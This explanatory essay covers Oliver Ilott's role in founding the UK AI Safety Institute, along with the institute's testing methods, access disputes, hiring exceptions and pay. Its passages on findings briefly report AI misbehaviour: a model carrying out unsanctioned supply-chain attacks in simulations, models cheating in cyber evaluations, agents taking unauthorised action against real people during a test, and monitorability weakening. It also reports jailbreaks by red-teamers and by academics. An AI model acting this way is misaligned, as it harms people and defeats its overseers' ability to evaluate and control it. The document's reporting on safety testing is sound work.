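# Oliver Ilott on hiring technical experts into government for AI safety

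## Oliver Ilott and the institute he directed

Oliver Ilott, who goes by Ollie, is a British civil servant and the founding director of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is a research organisation inside the government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them, and advise ministers on the risks. Ilott ran it from its start in 2023 until autumn 2025. Since August 2026 he has led the AI Taskforce, a separate unit that handles AI strategy and adoption for the prime minister.

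Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do, which here means understanding and testing frontier AI with its own staff. In early 2023 the UK had almost no such capacity. The institute was an attempt to build it quickly, and Ilott's job was to build the organisation around the scientists.

### A policy official's career

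Ilott came to AI from a career in policy. According to his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he was a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, and then worked on Brexit in the civil service from 2017 to 2020. He then led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's COVID Taskforce, and later became deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister, running the domestic affairs team in the No 10 private office, the officials who manage the prime minister's papers, meetings and decisions.

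Other biographies give him slightly larger roles. The speaker list for the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* lists him as having run the whole private office and negotiated Brexit. The narrower version is probably right, since a deputy principal private secretary works under a principal private secretary. It also matches the account of Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce from which AISI grew. Hogarth announced Ilott's appointment as the taskforce's director on 7 September 2023, in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and wrote that Ilott had led teams that worked on the Brexit negotiations and on passing the legislation.

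None of these biographies lists a job in AI research or engineering, and Hogarth did not hire him for that kind of experience. The progress report praises Ilott's reputation for recruiting and shaping teams, and credits him with "General Groves" energy, after Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project while physicists directed the science. The taskforce divided its work in much the same way. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, joined as research director, and Ilott led the civil service team.

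In August 2025 Ilott became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time. A director general ranks one step below the permanent secretary, the official who heads a department. His brief initially covered AI opportunities and AISI, so he still oversaw the institute after he stopped running it. By June 2026 his brief also included online harms, quantum technology, engineering biology, robotics and AI adoption, according to the biography on London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot* [sic] page.

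Ilott has held his present job since August 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He is the taskforce's senior official. According to the government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce, and Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it.

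### From taskforce to institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security.

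The first funding came in April 2023, when the government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose AI systems trained on massive data sets. The press release that named Hogarth as chair, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said the unit would seize the opportunities of these systems and advance their safety. By September Hogarth had narrowed the emphasis to risk, and the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

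Hogarth's progress report contains the only attempt from this period to quantify state capacity. DSIT, which had responsibility for AI policy, employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, but when Hogarth arrived in June 2023 only one of them was a frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. Hogarth wrote that, by that metric, capacity had grown by an order of magnitude. But years of experience don't measure what researchers can do once inside government, and almost any growth looks dramatic from a base of three years.

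The taskforce was legally part of DSIT, although Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". The department's permanent secretary answered for its spending, DSIT ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the Treasury applied the same controls to its money as to any other departmental money. Its one unusual feature was that Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the DSIT secretary of state.

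On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Sunak announced the creation of the AI Safety Institute (AISI). This changed the existing taskforce's status and name more than it created a new organisation. The government biography *Nate Burnikell*, about the taskforce's head of safety, describes the taskforce as becoming AISI at the summit. Ministers set out the plan in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper presented to Parliament whose foreword called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The paper stated policy but created no legal powers. A year later the government was still only planning to put the institute on a statutory footing, through an Act of Parliament that could give it powers and independence that ministers could not simply withdraw.

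The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In July 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. Responsibility for AISI passed to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* describes that office as a merger of No 10, a Manchester outpost called No 10 North, and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and cabinet. The new AI Taskforce went to the same office. According to Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, the taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham.

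The AI Taskforce of 2026, which Ilott also leads, is a different body from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which became AISI.

| Period | Name | Place in government | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to September 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT | Ian Hogarth (chair, from June) |
| September to November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT | Oliver Ilott (director), Hogarth (chair) |
| November 2023 to February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | Ilott |
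| February to autumn 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | Ilott |
| Autumn 2025 to August 2026 | AI Security Institute | DSIT, then the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Adam Beaumont (interim) |
| Since August 2026 | AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Henry de Zoete |

### What the institute does

Most of AISI's work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The clearest short description of the method is in *Our First Year*, a November 2024 essay by Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer. No single test settles whether a model is dangerous, so the staff combine several.

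The quickest test is an automated benchmark, which gives a rough measure of a model's abilities from its answers to hundreds of questions. Red-teaming takes longer, as specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model and probe what it will help with. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which resemble randomised controlled trials. Researchers recruit stand-ins for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, let them use AI on a potentially harmful task, and measure whether it makes them better at the task. These studies come closest to measuring what a government wants to know, because a model can answer exam questions about a subject without being much use to someone trying to do harm.

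In its first year AISI evaluated 16 models. The tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, AI agents' ability to act on their own, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that worked with it. Ilott and Leung were careful about what a test result means, and the institute does not certify any model as safe. It also withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, so outsiders cannot fully check its work. The institute published its first analysis of trends across its tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, only after two years of testing.

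The organisation is now large for a government research unit of its age. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The institute also has pre-deployment access to leading models, meaning that developers let it test them before public release. Its research now covers possible remedies as well as testing, including work on whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and how people could keep control of those that do not. It can also award more than £15 million in grants for research elsewhere.

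A letter from late November 2026 shows how this work reaches the top of government. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI had written to him the day before, and he read parts of the letter aloud. According to the transcript published by Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute advised that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, with "evidence that this is accelerating development", and that it is highly uncertain how far this will go. The institute also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister was quoting his own officials on a technical question about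 frontier AI, whereas three years earlier the responsible department had one person who could have drafted such advice.

### Who directs it now

Henry de Zoete directs the institute as of December 2026. Sources from earlier in the year may name Adam Beaumont, who was director then.

Beaumont became interim director in the autumn of 2025, after Ilott's promotion, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Transformer took his appointment as a sign that the institute's focus on national security would last. According to his government biography, *Interim Director*, he has also led an AI research lab. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Burnikell, the taskforce's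 former head of safety, became chief strategy officer at the same time. The November letter to Burnham, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), went out under both their names.

The institute's website correctly lists de Zoete as director but still places AISI inside DSIT, which no longer exists.

De Zoete was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the work on both the Bletchley summit and the creation of AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He is more of a political figure than Ilott. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he was a Conservative special adviser and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit, before he returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. He is now the institute's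 director under a Labour prime minister, which suggests it has kept some support across party lines.

Hogarth is still chair. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, and she also advises Ilott's new unit on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### What Ilott has said in public

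Ilott has published very little under his name for someone who directed the institute for two years. The main text is "Our First Year", which argues that governments need an empirical understanding of AI risk and acknowledges that the founders had "no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be". He wrote it with Leung in the institutional "we", so readers can't tell which sentences are his. It is also an anniversary essay that ends with a recruitment pitch, so neither of them had much reason to dwell on what had gone wrong.

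Parliamentary hearings add nothing about Ilott's first months in the post. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that Hogarth spoke for the taskforce when the Lords took evidence on large language models on 12 September 2023, five days after Ilott's appointment was announced. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists two witnesses at a Commons hearing on AI governance the week after the Bletchley summit: Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a DSIT director general.

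Ilott was on the speaker list for the AI Standards Hub summit in London in March 2025, and the organisers put recordings of both days online. London Tech Week listed him for a session on 8 June 2026 called "The Next Wave of AI: Building, Scaling and Winning from the UK", but its page has only the title and his biography. His reports for the Institute for Government, such as *Making Policy Stick* (2016), might show how he thinks about government in general, but they came out seven years before the taskforce existed and are not evidence of his views on AI.

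So other people made most of the argument usually associated with the institute's early days. Hogarth wrote the 2023 progress report in the first person, and its remarks about hiring "at start-up speed" and companies "marking their own homework" are his. He mentions Ilott as the new director in a passage of thanks.

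## The case for technical experts inside government

Ilott did sign "Our First Year", which is mostly a record of what the institute had built by November 2024 and gives only a few paragraphs to why a government should test AI models at all. Ilott and Leung argue, roughly, that some risks from AI are so grave that governments have to deal with them, and that researchers can measure those risks, so nobody needs to argue about them in the abstract. They say this measurement takes skilled staff and purpose-built tools. With those measurements, a government has "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

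Ilott and Leung call the gravest risks "the sober responsibility of governments", but they assert this more than they defend it. Their examples are cyber-attacks, models that resist human control, and the manipulation of whole populations. The claim is hard to dispute for cyber-attacks, since states already guard against them whatever tools the attacker uses. Persuasion is a more awkward case, because any government has its own interest in what changes people's political opinions. The institute has published a study which found that chatbots can do so, according to The Star.

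Ilott and Leung write that "AI safety isn't sci-fi". If people fear that a model could help with a cyber-attack, they say, "let's measure that risk". This is a blunter version of a theme in the institute's founding paper, in which DSIT hoped to move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical". Some risks are easier to measure than others. Testers can see whether a model completes a hacking exercise, but it is much harder to design a test for whether a future system would evade its operators in a situation that no one has staged.

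The essay is most concrete about staff and tools, the part of the argument closest to Ilott's own job. The institute's staff spent thousands of hours building evaluation suites (sets of tests for each area of concern), and they needed infrastructure to run several testing exercises at once.

### Why the experts should work for the government

In their essay, Ilott and Leung do not explain why the testers should be government staff, although the whole institute depends on that assumption. A minister could accept their argument and still hire a consultancy. The reasons for using government staff are in the founding paper and in an interview Leung gave two months after the essay.

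One of DSIT's reasons was that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. The early tests used less of that knowledge than one might expect from this. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the institute's testers used stand-ins instead of entering classified information into the models, which ran on the companies' own computers. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed experimental advice on one can do the same for a dangerous virus. An outside biologist could ask those questions too, but officials with access to secret material are probably better placed to judge which harmless virus is a fair substitute and how much the answer would help a real attacker.

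DSIT also complained that nobody outside the AI companies could verify their safety tests. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the firms that made them, with no common standard of quality. That is a good reason for independent testing, though universities are independent too. DSIT also made the more general point that governments can make effective policy on AI only if they understand it better than they did in 2023. This is a stronger argument for an in-house team, because a department that buys a technical report still needs somebody who can judge its quality.

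Leung's reason was legitimacy. Leung told TIME that whoever makes the pivotal decisions about AI should be "a public-interest body that is genuinely representing people", which in Leung's view leaves only governments. This is a reason for governments to make the decisions, but it doesn't show that they should also do the testing. The institute itself decides very little. DSIT stated at the outset that the institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

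Testing affects decisions because ministers who can't check what a company tells them about its model will tend to rely on the company's account, even if they have the formal authority to decide. This is probably the best version of the case for in-house experts, but it is a reconstruction, and Ilott does not make the argument in "Our First Year".

### What the experts have found

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, up from 16 models in its first year.

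The Star describes a red-teaming session in the spring of 2026 in which four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for help making anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The same red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers pass such findings to the developers, who try to fix the weakness and report back.

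The time it takes to get past a model's safeguards is a useful measure of their strength. A universal jailbreak is a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way.

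Other tests track what models can do. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. A minister could hardly have got a number like this from the companies, since each knows its own models best and the trend covers models from all of them.

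The institute's most recent results concern how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In September 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers the target relies on.) In December 2026 its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, from tests of unreleased models, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

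### What a test can't settle

A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because a better attacker might have succeeded. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and that outsiders lacked the access to run some of the necessary experiments. For these reasons, the institute reports the dangers it finds but never certifies that a model is safe.

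Even the positive findings depend on how the testers set up the test. Evaluators usually cap the computing power that an AI agent may use on a task, and the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears and how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its researchers also study whether models recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which would undermine the method. These problems don't refute the claim that the risks are measurable, but a minister who sees a single score needs someone on staff who knows how the testers got it. Ilott and Leung don't make this argument for in-house experts.

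Secrecy makes the results harder for anyone else to assess. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute withheld many of its findings and, citing security and intellectual property, did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. Since then it has published much more, including evaluations of named models. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a finding would show people how to carry out an attack. But it means voters have to trust the institute in much the same way that its founders did not want to trust the companies.

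A government can also read the results and do nothing, as the "if" in "if, when and how to intervene" allows. The institute's trends report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. In early 2025 the institute was working on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that could trigger stricter rules, but ministers would have to write those rules.

The institute's November letter to Burnham is the best test so far of whether its advice influences a government. The letter's central conclusion, which the institute called highly uncertain, was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as The Straits Times reported. Burnham responded quickly. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety through the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's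 Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The experts had the prime minister's attention, but nothing in the announcement obliges an AI company to do anything. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

### Access depends on goodwill

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that the leading AI companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, officials in Downing Street did not yet know what the phrase meant.

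Officials first asked the companies for the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and inspect it directly. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and handing them to one government would have made it harder to turn down the next. Officials then realised they could do the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. The dispute began in the summer of 2023, before Ilott's appointment, so it is not evidence about his judgement.

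Because the tests ran on the companies' computers, a company's staff might watch them, and some researchers worried that the company could then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves.

Officials concluded from this that they should keep the companies friendly. Irving told TIME that it is hard to avoid that kind of relationship "in a purely voluntary regime". He also said that the institute would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them. Because the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, it has a reason to be gentle with them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has been.

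The institute has benefited from the companies' goodwill. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days later. The arrangement broke down in September, though British diplomacy towards the companies had little to do with it. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners saw them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

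The Trump administration reversed its request in October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The staff and tools that Ilott and Leung describe were all in place throughout this short period, but they were of little use for new American models.

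### Whether someone else could do the job

Universities can do part of this work. Without a government laboratory, academics in Italy recently used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions. Academics can also publish more freely than officials. But they are at a disadvantage in studying unreleased models, which companies share with very few outsiders, and questions that involve classified knowledge.

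Contractors are a more serious alternative than they were in 2023, when DSIT could find only a few private organisations that evaluated the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a British industry that has since grown up around the institute, including Apollo Research and Faculty AI. They suggest that the institute help set the requirements for testing AI in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation body then certify firms that meet them. Private firms could then take over a lot of routine work, but the government would still need in-house technical experts to write the requirements.

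A regulator could have the power to compel companies, which the institute lacks, but it would need the same scarce experts. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister compared the present with the early factory laws, which achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but it is also uncomfortable for the government. Britain now has the opposite problem, with more than a hundred technical experts on frontier AI but no law that lets them demand a model.

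Keeping the work in-house has a drawback that the essay does not mention. The institute's staff test what a model could do for an attacker by giving it access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one such cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The institute disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Contractors or academics who ran the same experiments would face the same danger, perhaps with less help from the national cyber agency. But when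 the tester is part of the state, the government is responsible for any accidents the tests cause as well as for the warnings they produce.

### The legislation that has not arrived

Ilott and Leung responded to the problem of voluntary access at the end of their essay by pointing to the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. They called this a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work, and said it would give developers long-term clarity about how to deal with the institute. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding regulation for companies developing the most powerful models. TIME noted that new laws could also require those companies to share information with the government.

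Two years later the institute still had no such power. On 17 November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that it could not compel companies to share their models and would need legislation to do so. Ministers have hinted at new laws. In October Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government was planning "tweaks to legislation", and Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But on 30 November the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass only one bill, which deals with the cyber security of essential services, data centres and IT providers. On this evidence, the statutory footing is still only a plan as of December 2026.

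An Act would help most with access. It could also protect the institute from a future minister who disliked its findings. It would not make the tests better at ruling out danger, and its power over the companies that matter most would be uncertain, because nearly all of them are American. If the White House again asked OpenAI or Anthropic to withhold a model while British law required the company to hand it over, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments.

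## The start-up model: structure, hiring and pay

The institute still has no law of its own, but it recruited more than a hundred technical staff under existing civil service rules, partly by persuading the regulator to make exceptions. Its leaders liked to call it a start-up inside government.

Hogarth was using the start-up comparison by September 2023. The following May, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he wrote of "this vision of a startup inside the government". Ilott and Leung used it that November in "Our First Year", describing the institute as having the agility of technology companies and the gravitas of the state. The institute still calls itself "a startup in the government" on its website. None of them defined the term, so the best guide to its meaning is how they set up the institute.

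Hogarth, the chair, knew the technology industry, and Ilott, the director, knew Whitehall. According to TIME, officials modelled the original taskforce on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. The taskforce had the prime minister's backing and £100 million before it had a research team. The Star puts the government's total funding since then at £360 million. The research leaders came from outside the civil service. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, while Yarin Gal and the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield were Oxford academics. The advisory board included the director of GCHQ and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers.

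Unlike a start-up, the taskforce spent its money under ordinary Treasury controls, and the institute can't offer its staff the shares that make early employees rich when a start-up succeeds. Its main freedom was in hiring, and it had to negotiate for that. In his 2024 report, Hogarth mentioned "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without describing them.

### How the institute got its hiring exceptions

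Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must appoint civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets this rule and audits how departments follow it. In an ordinary competition, the department advertises the job with its selection criteria, assesses candidates against those criteria, and records each candidate's outcome.

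The rule protects applicants from favouritism, but the process is slow by the standards of AI companies. The researchers AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In *Rewiring the State*, a talk about bringing engineers into No 10, Mulgrew (2026) complained that the standard process is good for many things but not necessarily for finding exceptional technical talent.

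The Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments used exceptions for 4,498 of their 60,544 appointments in 2024–25, or about one in 13, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report (2025). A department can usually make a temporary appointment on its own authority, but it needs the Commission's approval in advance if the job is at director level or the salary reaches the minimum for a director.

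Some of AISI's engineers earned a director's salary without having a director's responsibilities, so under the normal rules each of them needed a separate business case.

In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Commission. It argued that its team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal, and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". A class approval covers several exceptional appointments before the department knows whom it will appoint, as long as the department keeps to agreed conditions. For AISI, the conditions covered the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments and monitored them. It raised the number as AISI improved its processes and reporting, and has since offered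 the same arrangement to other organisations.

Ilott was director throughout 2024, but the Commission's account does not mention him. It quotes Leung, who said the new process let the institute "compete successfully" for people in demand with employers worldwide.

The names of the most highly paid recruits are public. For the six months from April 2025, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at AISI, including software engineers, research scientists, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. AISI was the only organisation on the list using class approvals to hire people directly, as the other 18 people, spread across four departments and agencies, were all on secondment from other employers. The true number at AISI may be higher, because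 the Commission leaves out people whose names are confidential.

It is hard to tell how much time this saved, because the Commission's account gives no hiring times for AISI before or after the change. In 2024–25 the Commission received 126 requests for new exceptional appointments at this level of pay and rejected none, though it approved 12 only in part. AISI would therefore probably have got most of its candidates without the class approvals, which spared it the paperwork and the wait. Its own selection process still takes much longer than a week. Applicants for a technical job in September 2026 could expect up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders.

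Security vetting is a separate obstacle. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but its *Careers* page says that the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that these rules can stop recent arrivals from sharing what they know in classified settings. This is a weakness in the model, because DSIT had justified a government laboratory partly by its access to secret knowledge, and recruits from abroad may have to wait years for that access.

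### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The department had one AI researcher in June 2023. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that by February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30 and had announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. The latest official figure, in DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, is over 100 technical staff. The institute has grown, although "technical staff" is probably a broader category than the "researchers" counted earlier.

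The whole organisation is larger. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which recruited one of the institute's senior strategists as its chief executive in 2026, wrote that AISI had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. That figure presumably includes the policy and operations teams.

The data science team at No 10 placed a couple of its fellows in the institute at the start. Its fellowship recruits only from outside government and accepts fewer than one in a hundred applicants. Ilott praised one of the fellows in the No10 Innovation Fellows' *Testimonials*, one of the few public statements in his name alone. He wrote that the fellow had led the institute's work on "the world's first pre-deployment testing of a frontier AI system". The fellow then ran a project on whether models could write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim) and added several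 university-level hacking exercises to the institute's tests.

Recruitment sites publish favourable testimonials, but Ilott's is specific, and it shows how much the institute relied on one outsider for one of its most important early tests. Ilott does not name the fellow. Mulgrew names Harry Coppock as an early fellow who led work on Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, but Coppock may not be the person Ilott meant.

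### What a researcher earns

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting for the team that attacks models' safeguards. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert sets out the full pay scale. Each salary combines a civil service base with a technical allowance, which is extra pay for scarce technical skills.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
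| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base is roughly what an ordinary official at the same level earns. At Level 7, the allowance nearly doubles pay, from £74,605 to £145,000. However, the institute makes pension contributions only on the base, at a rate of 28.97%, or about £21,600 a year at Level 7. The same rate on the whole salary would come to about £42,000.

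Because the institute fixes the total, a rise in the base does not necessarily increase anyone's pay. An earlier AI Security Institute advert offered the same £85,000 to £95,000 at Level 4, but with a base of £42,495. The base has since risen by £4,860 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a new recruit gets a slightly better pension but no extra pay.

AI companies pay far more. According to The Star, many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. The institute's top rate of £145,000 is about $195,000, so even a $2 million package would be about ten times as much. The institute would consider paying more than £145,000 for its research director, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Director* advert, but no plausible government salary would close a gap of this size.

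However, AISI pays well compared with other public-interest research employers in Britain. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised for senior research associates at £57,000 to £58,482, less than AISI's Level 3. The allowance therefore makes AISI competitive with universities and similar employers. It also makes the pay cut bearable for people from industry, though they still need a reason to accept it.

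### Geoffrey Irving

In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that the taskforce could probably attract capable researchers, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had proposed debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. Hogarth announced Irving's appointment as a research director in February 2024, and Irving started work that April.

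In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for the move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that market pressure pushed even well-meaning companies to put speed before caution, so governments had to help them coordinate. He also thought he would have more influence at the institute, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice told him to go.

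Irving also had a more personal reason for leaving. Safety work inside an AI company also helps the company build better AI. He believed that the benefits often outweighed this risk, but living with that argument from day to day made him uneasy in a way that a higher salary would not have done much to change, and he was relieved to leave.

He became chief scientist, and in 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He called the institute his favourite job so far and said he would keep advising it. He also said he had been wrong to assume, when he left DeepMind, that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies. He now thought independent organisations could do much more of it.

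Irving's next job was as chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Two members of AISI's alignment team were also founders, and more of its researchers joined them. Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

### Jade Leung

Leung led the governance team at OpenAI until October 2023, when she left for the institute. Billy Perrigo, who profiled her for TIME, wrote that she took a big pay cut and thought it worthwhile for the chance to shape how people govern AI. By May 2024 she was chief technology officer, responsible for hiring researchers and designing the tests. She later became the prime minister's adviser on AI while remaining chief technology officer.

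She gave up both at the end of September 2026 because of what the Cabinet Office called personal circumstances. Besides her new roles at the institute and the AI Taskforce, she took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. The government had not chosen a replacement adviser to the prime minister when it announced the change.

### Keeping people, and losing them

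Neither Irving nor Leung gave money or bureaucracy as a reason for leaving, but this is weak evidence that pay and procedure do no harm, because people seldom complain about an employer they are still advising. Both stayed for more than two years, though, in jobs some of their colleagues think of as a "tour of duty". The institute wants research directors for at least 12 months, and a 2026 advert on the jobs site Built In, *Cybersecurity Engineer*, specifies 24.

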